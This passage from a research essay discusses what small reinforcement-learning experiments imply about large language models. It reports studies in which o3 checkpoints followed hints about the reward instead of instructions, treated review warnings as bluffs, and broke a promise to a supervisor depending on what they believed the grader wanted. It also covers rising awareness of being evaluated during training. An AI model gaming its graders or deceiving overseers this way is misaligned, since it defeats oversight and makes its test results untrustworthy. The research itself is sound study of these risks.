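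An agent trained only on the exit would go north in every row, so no edit to its knowledge of the rooms could change its behaviour. To test unused structure, the researcher therefore has to combine the edit with the change of goal described earlier. If the agent's first choice for the red room is east without the edit and west with it, the agent is using knowledge that its original goal never required.

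## What a small environment can show about a large system

Imagine that researchers train ten agents to follow the signal in the lamp corridor, and that eight of them end up tracking the lamp, which never affected their reward. The researchers want to know what this implies about a language model with billions of weights that has also had training on reward. They might draw four conclusions:

- Training on reward *can* leave an agent with knowledge it doesn't need.
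- The claim that such training *always* removes useless knowledge is false.
- The *mechanism* that preserved the lamp in these networks also operates in the language model.
- Useless facts will survive at a similar *rate* in language models, in about 80% of training runs.

If the controls rule out other explanations, the first two conclusions follow directly, and a single agent would have been enough to show them. The third needs evidence about the language model itself, and the fourth has almost no support.

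### Possibilities and counterexamples

Showing that something can happen in a small environment refutes the claim that it is impossible. The lamp experiment showed that a language model doesn't necessarily lack a piece of knowledge just because its reward never required it. The Sokoban agents learned to plan without a built-in planner, so the absence of one doesn't prove that a language model can't plan. Neither result shows that a particular language model has the knowledge or makes plans.

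Failing to find something is much weaker evidence than finding it. If none of the ten agents had tracked the lamp, up to 26% of agents trained the same way might still track it, at the 95% confidence level.

A counterexample refutes only claims that cover it. Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle counts against the claim that every successful agent has a world model, but not against the narrower claim that every agent that succeeds at a wide range of tasks has one. People who hold the broader view can adopt the narrower one instead, but the toy result is still useful because they then have to state the conditions under which they expect an agent to have a world model.

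### Mechanisms

A mechanism carries over only if the large system has the parts that make it work. Lambrechts and colleagues found that networks continued to lose information about irrelevant variables after their policy was already optimal, probably because Q-learning kept correcting errors in the predicted values. The method that Xiong and colleagues used on language models compares several answers with their average, so it doesn't need a network that predicts values and has no value errors to correct, although something else could have the same effect. Researchers can often check this by listing the parts before they train anything.

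### Rates and sizes

Eight agents out of ten is a loose estimate even for the corridor, since the 95% confidence interval for further runs of the same experiment is 44% to 97%. The result gives no interval for other environments, because the researchers didn't draw the corridor at random from a population of environments that also includes programming and web browsing.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how quickly a measured size can stop applying. The study asks when reinforcement learning makes an agent in a small world switch to a new action after its own failures, instead of sticking to what it already tended to do. Training works on groups of attempts, and the deciding quantity is the expected number of groups that contain a success with the new action. If each of the $G$ attempts in a group has a chance $p$ of such a success, then $M$ groups are expected to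 include

$$M\left(1 - (1-p)^G\right)$$

successful ones. With $p = 0.001$, eight attempts per group and 1,000 groups, that makes about eight.

The agent discovers the new action and generalises it only above some threshold; otherwise it keeps to its old tendency. A single formula fitted to thirteen training recipes correctly predicted the result for a left-out recipe that lay between the others, but it failed for lower learning rates and for new model sizes. Larger models may well have a threshold too, since training can't strengthen an action that never succeeds, but its value has to be measured again for them.

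Some measurements from a small environment carry over to larger systems better than others. Hilton and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied how the best model size $N$ grows with the amount of computation $C$ used in training, a relationship of the form $N = kC^a$. In a toy environment based on images of handwritten digits, changing how far ahead an agent had to look (the horizon) mostly changed the coefficient $k$ and left the exponent $a$ alone. If $a$ were 0.5, a hundred times more computation would call for a model ten times larger at either horizon, but finding the actual size at a new horizon would require a new measurement.

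### What changes with scale

Four differences between a corridor agent and a language model affect what each is likely to know.

A language model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward, so if it later shows knowledge beyond what the task requires, that knowledge may not have come from reward training. Pretraining also determines which ways of solving a task the model tries first.

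The research group Geodesic illustrates the second effect. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a learner with three possible actions. Each has a number $\theta_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $r_i$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward, training follows

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

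Training strengthens an action more if it earns more than average, and also if the learner already chooses it often. Suppose one action solves a task by consulting a model of the environment, another solves it by following a rule of thumb, and a third fails. The first two earn 1 and the third earns 0. If the learner starts out using the model 20% of the time and the rule 10% of the time, solving the equations shows that by the time it fails only 1% of the time, it uses the model 92.5% of the time and the rule 6.5%. The ratio of model to rule grows from 2:1 to about 14:1 even though both earn the same reward. With the starting numbers reversed, the learner would have ended up mostly using the rule.

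*Tasks are more varied.* An agent therefore uses more of the facts about its environment, and less of what it learns is surplus. Variety also favours a world model or a general rule over stored responses, as in the maze with a million layouts.

A large network has more capacity, so it has less need to discard information about the lamp than one with 32 hidden units. But it can also store many more responses, so it can go longer without learning a world model.

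*Training rarely reaches the optimum.* Stopping early leaves traces of earlier learning and can also change which strategy a model ends up with. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work on a task earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. A learner that starts with little tendency to cheat first learns to do the work, and switches to cheating only if training continues long enough. A mathematically correct proof about the end of training would therefore be wrong about a model whose training stopped earlier.

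Three of these differences (pretraining, spare capacity and early stopping) make surplus knowledge more likely to survive in a large model. If a small network forgets the lamp, that is therefore weak evidence that a large one would. But if small networks retain information about the lamp even when their capacity is limited, a lack of capacity is unlikely to make a larger network forget it.

### When a theorem carries over

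A proof covers only the cases that meet its assumptions. The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues, for example, guarantees nothing about a language model that sees only part of its environment's state, or that fails completely on even one of the goals the theorem covers. The conclusion might still be true of such a model, as it was for the agents in the environment with twenty states, but researchers would have to test that by experiment.

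Geodesic's proof assumes exact gradient steps. Under that assumption, if two actions share the highest reward, the more probable one keeps gaining probability relative to the other as long as some worse action remains. Real training instead estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. When Geodesic simulated this, starting with the two best actions equally likely, different runs ended up favouring different actions, and the runs differed more with smaller batches and larger steps. So in real training the proof describes a tendency, which luck in the first few steps can reverse.

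### An equation for reasoning about reward

Researchers have used toy models to interpret language models' knowledge of how their own training scores them. A program called a grader often does the scoring. A model can earn full reward by doing each task well without representing the grader, so it has little use for such a representation. *Physics of RL* calls a model *reward-seeking* if it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. The essay discusses when such reasoning should emerge.

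The essay divides a model's attempts at a task into two kinds. With probability $p$ the model reasons about reward, and then earns $S$ on average. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the task and earns $L$. Its expected reward is

$$J = pS + (1-p)L$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of an underlying number, $z$ for $p$, $x$ for $S$ and $y$ for $L$. If training follows the gradient of $J$, these numbers change at the rates

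$$\dot z = a\,p(1-p)(S-L), \qquad \dot x = b\,p\,S(1-S), \qquad \dot y = c\,(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

Reasoning about reward becomes more common while it yields more reward than habit does. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model practises it, and more slowly as it nears perfection. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the *learnabilities*, which set how fast each quantity can change.

Learning can also transfer between environments. If there are $N$ identical environments and a fraction $k$ of what the model learns in one carries over to each of the others, learnability is multiplied by $1 + k(N-1)$. In one of the essay's main examples, reasoning about reward transfers well, while local habits hardly transfer.

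The table gives approximate solutions of the equations when all the learnabilities are 1, $S = 0.8$, $L = 0.5$, and the model initially reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. In this example, reasoning about reward and the skill that goes with it transfer completely, and local habits don't transfer at all.

| | Start | One environment, at time 100 | 100 environments, at time 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
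| Attempts that involve reasoning about reward | 1% | 0.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Skill when reasoning about reward | 0.80 | 0.82 | Over 0.99 |
| Skill of local habits | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

In a single environment, the model practises its habits 99% of the time. The habits overtake its skill at reasoning about reward before time 7, and from then on such reasoning is a disadvantage. With 100 environments, every attempt that involves reasoning about reward strengthens that skill in all of them, and the skill takes over before time 5, while the habits are still mediocre.

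As long as $p$ is small, the outcome depends only on the product $Np$. A model that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% therefore needs ten times as many environments. This agrees with the nearly straight line in the essay's log-log plot of the required number of environments against the starting probability.

The result depends on the assumption about transfer between environments. If local habits also transferred completely, all three learnabilities would rise a hundredfold. Training would go through the same stages a hundred times faster, and reasoning about reward would still lose, as it does with one environment. Whether diverse training favours reward-seeking in a real model therefore depends on how much local habits transfer, which the equations can't determine.

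The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another. Reward-seeking still increases with the number of environments if it gives an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as habits do. But these simulations include a scale adjusted separately for each arrangement of environments, so they are better evidence for the slope of the relationship than for how many environments reward-seeking requires.

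*Physics of RL* assumes that each attempt belongs entirely to one kind, that transfers simply add up, and that improving one skill never improves the other. It notes that these assumptions may be unrealistic. A commenter adds that the paper's model ignores the effort of developing a skill. If reasoning about reward only works by drawing on local habits, an agent might do better to keep improving those habits.

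### A toy prompt and a real model

The other example puts a real language model in a toy situation. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests three versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Two were saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, one early and one late. The third is the released version, which also had safety training. The model is told to output one kind of number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn the reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint.

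*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar exchange with odd and even reversed. The user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

The late copy gamed more often than the early copy and the released model, regardless of how the researchers worded the instructions. It didn't follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", but it did so more and more often during training when the name was "score" or "grade", so it wasn't just copying a conspicuous number. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The late copy sometimes gamed even when the prompt described following the hint as misaligned or warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it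 reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

The experiment tests the large system itself, so there is no need to generalize from small networks to large ones. But it uses only one artificial prompt, and the result may not generalize to the rest of the model's behavior. It shows that capabilities training can strengthen a preference for hints about reward over instructions, at least on this prompt.

The post doesn't establish why the model has this preference. One commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious cheat, so this one probably cares about reward in the current episode. The author replies that capabilities training hadn't yet given the model any reason to hide misbehaviour, and that its convoluted reasoning is consistent with several motives. It is also unclear whether safety training removed the preference or partly hid it.

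### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported a related change in the same training run. They gave copies of o3 alignment tests, which check whether a model will lie or break rules under pressure. The share of answers in which the model's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment environments.

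In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. Metagaming rose on both types of test, while the narrower kind of awareness stayed at zero on capabilities tests.

In a test where the model can falsify safety records, metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase. In another test, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring too high would block its deployment. Mentions of evaluation rose during training in this version, but not when a low score would block deployment, so general talk about tests doesn't fully explain the increase either.

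Several rival explanations remain:

- *The model may only have become more explicit.* The figures count written reasoning, so an early copy that noticed the test without mentioning it would count as unaware.
- *It may have become better at recognising contrived situations.* A more capable reader would spot more tests even if training never favoured reasoning about graders. The zero on capabilities tests doesn't rule this out, because those weren't alignment tests. The wider rise in metagaming is harder to explain this way.
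- *Its vocabulary changed.* Late in training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario. An automated judge may not classify early and late reasoning equally well.
- *Something particular to this training run may have caused the rise.* Newer runs at OpenAI also showed more metagaming, which makes this less likely.

The rise is consistent with *Physics of RL*, but also with almost any process that increases with training. Two percentages aren't enough to distinguish one rising curve from another. The essay's hypothesis is about the number of environments, which the run didn't vary.

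The 20.6% also depends heavily on the tests. In samples of ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding assistant and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These samples came from different models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a rate measured in one set of situations is a poor predictor of the rate in another, even among large systems.

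### Building in the result

A sceptic would say that designers of toy models build in the results they find. They choose the rewards, observations and network size, and they can keep changing the design until the effect appears. If chance alone would produce an apparent effect in 5% of designs, someone who tries 20 independent designs has a 64% chance of finding at least one. *Physics of RL* goes further, since its example assumes the difference in transfer that makes reward-seeking win. A milder version of this criticism applies to the number prompt, because the researchers designed it after seeing o3 reason about graders in other tests.

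This objection has limited force against claims about what can happen. If an honest measurement shows that a reward-trained agent tracks the lamp, it doesn't matter how many corridors the designer tried first. The objection is much stronger against claims about mechanisms and rates, and defenders of toy models have three ways to answer it.

Researchers can *record predictions before the experiment*. *Physics of RL* proposes training a language model to reason about reward more often than it otherwise would, then measuring skill, learnability and transfer in separate environments. The equations would use these measurements to predict what happens when the model trains in many environments together. Researchers could publish the predicted number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over, so that they couldn't adjust their assumptions afterwards. If reward-seeking took over even though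 local habits transferred just as well, the simple version of the equations, which assumes identical environments, would be wrong.

Researchers can also *test across sizes*. In the corridor, they could fit a formula to the loss of lamp information in networks with 32 and 256 hidden units, then use it to predict the loss at 2,048. A correct prediction would still leave a large gap between these networks and a language model, but if the formula failed, like the one fitted to the thirteen recipes, researchers would have no basis for applying it to a language model.

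The last is to *make a matching measurement in the large system*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward-seeking. The researchers changed what o3 believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match, much as one would edit the rooms in a maze agent's map. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

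Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed for its task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. On harmless questions of coding style, the grader's influence also grew, on average, over four stages of training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. This is better evidence that the agent uses a world model than the figures for written reasoning are, because it measures what the agent does when its belief changes.

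The method has had some independent checks. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On one style question, the grader's average influence was 86 percentage points in the first model, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the second model, the figures were 15 and 2. The results were less reassuring for a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users. Measured by this method, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks.

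The sceptic's objection applies here too. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results were reliable, and the extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways. The Redwood Research models partly address the first problem because they weren't used in those revisions. The evidence of a rise during training still comes from a single run. Nobody varied the number of environments in that run, so the main hypothesis of *Physics of RL* remains untested.
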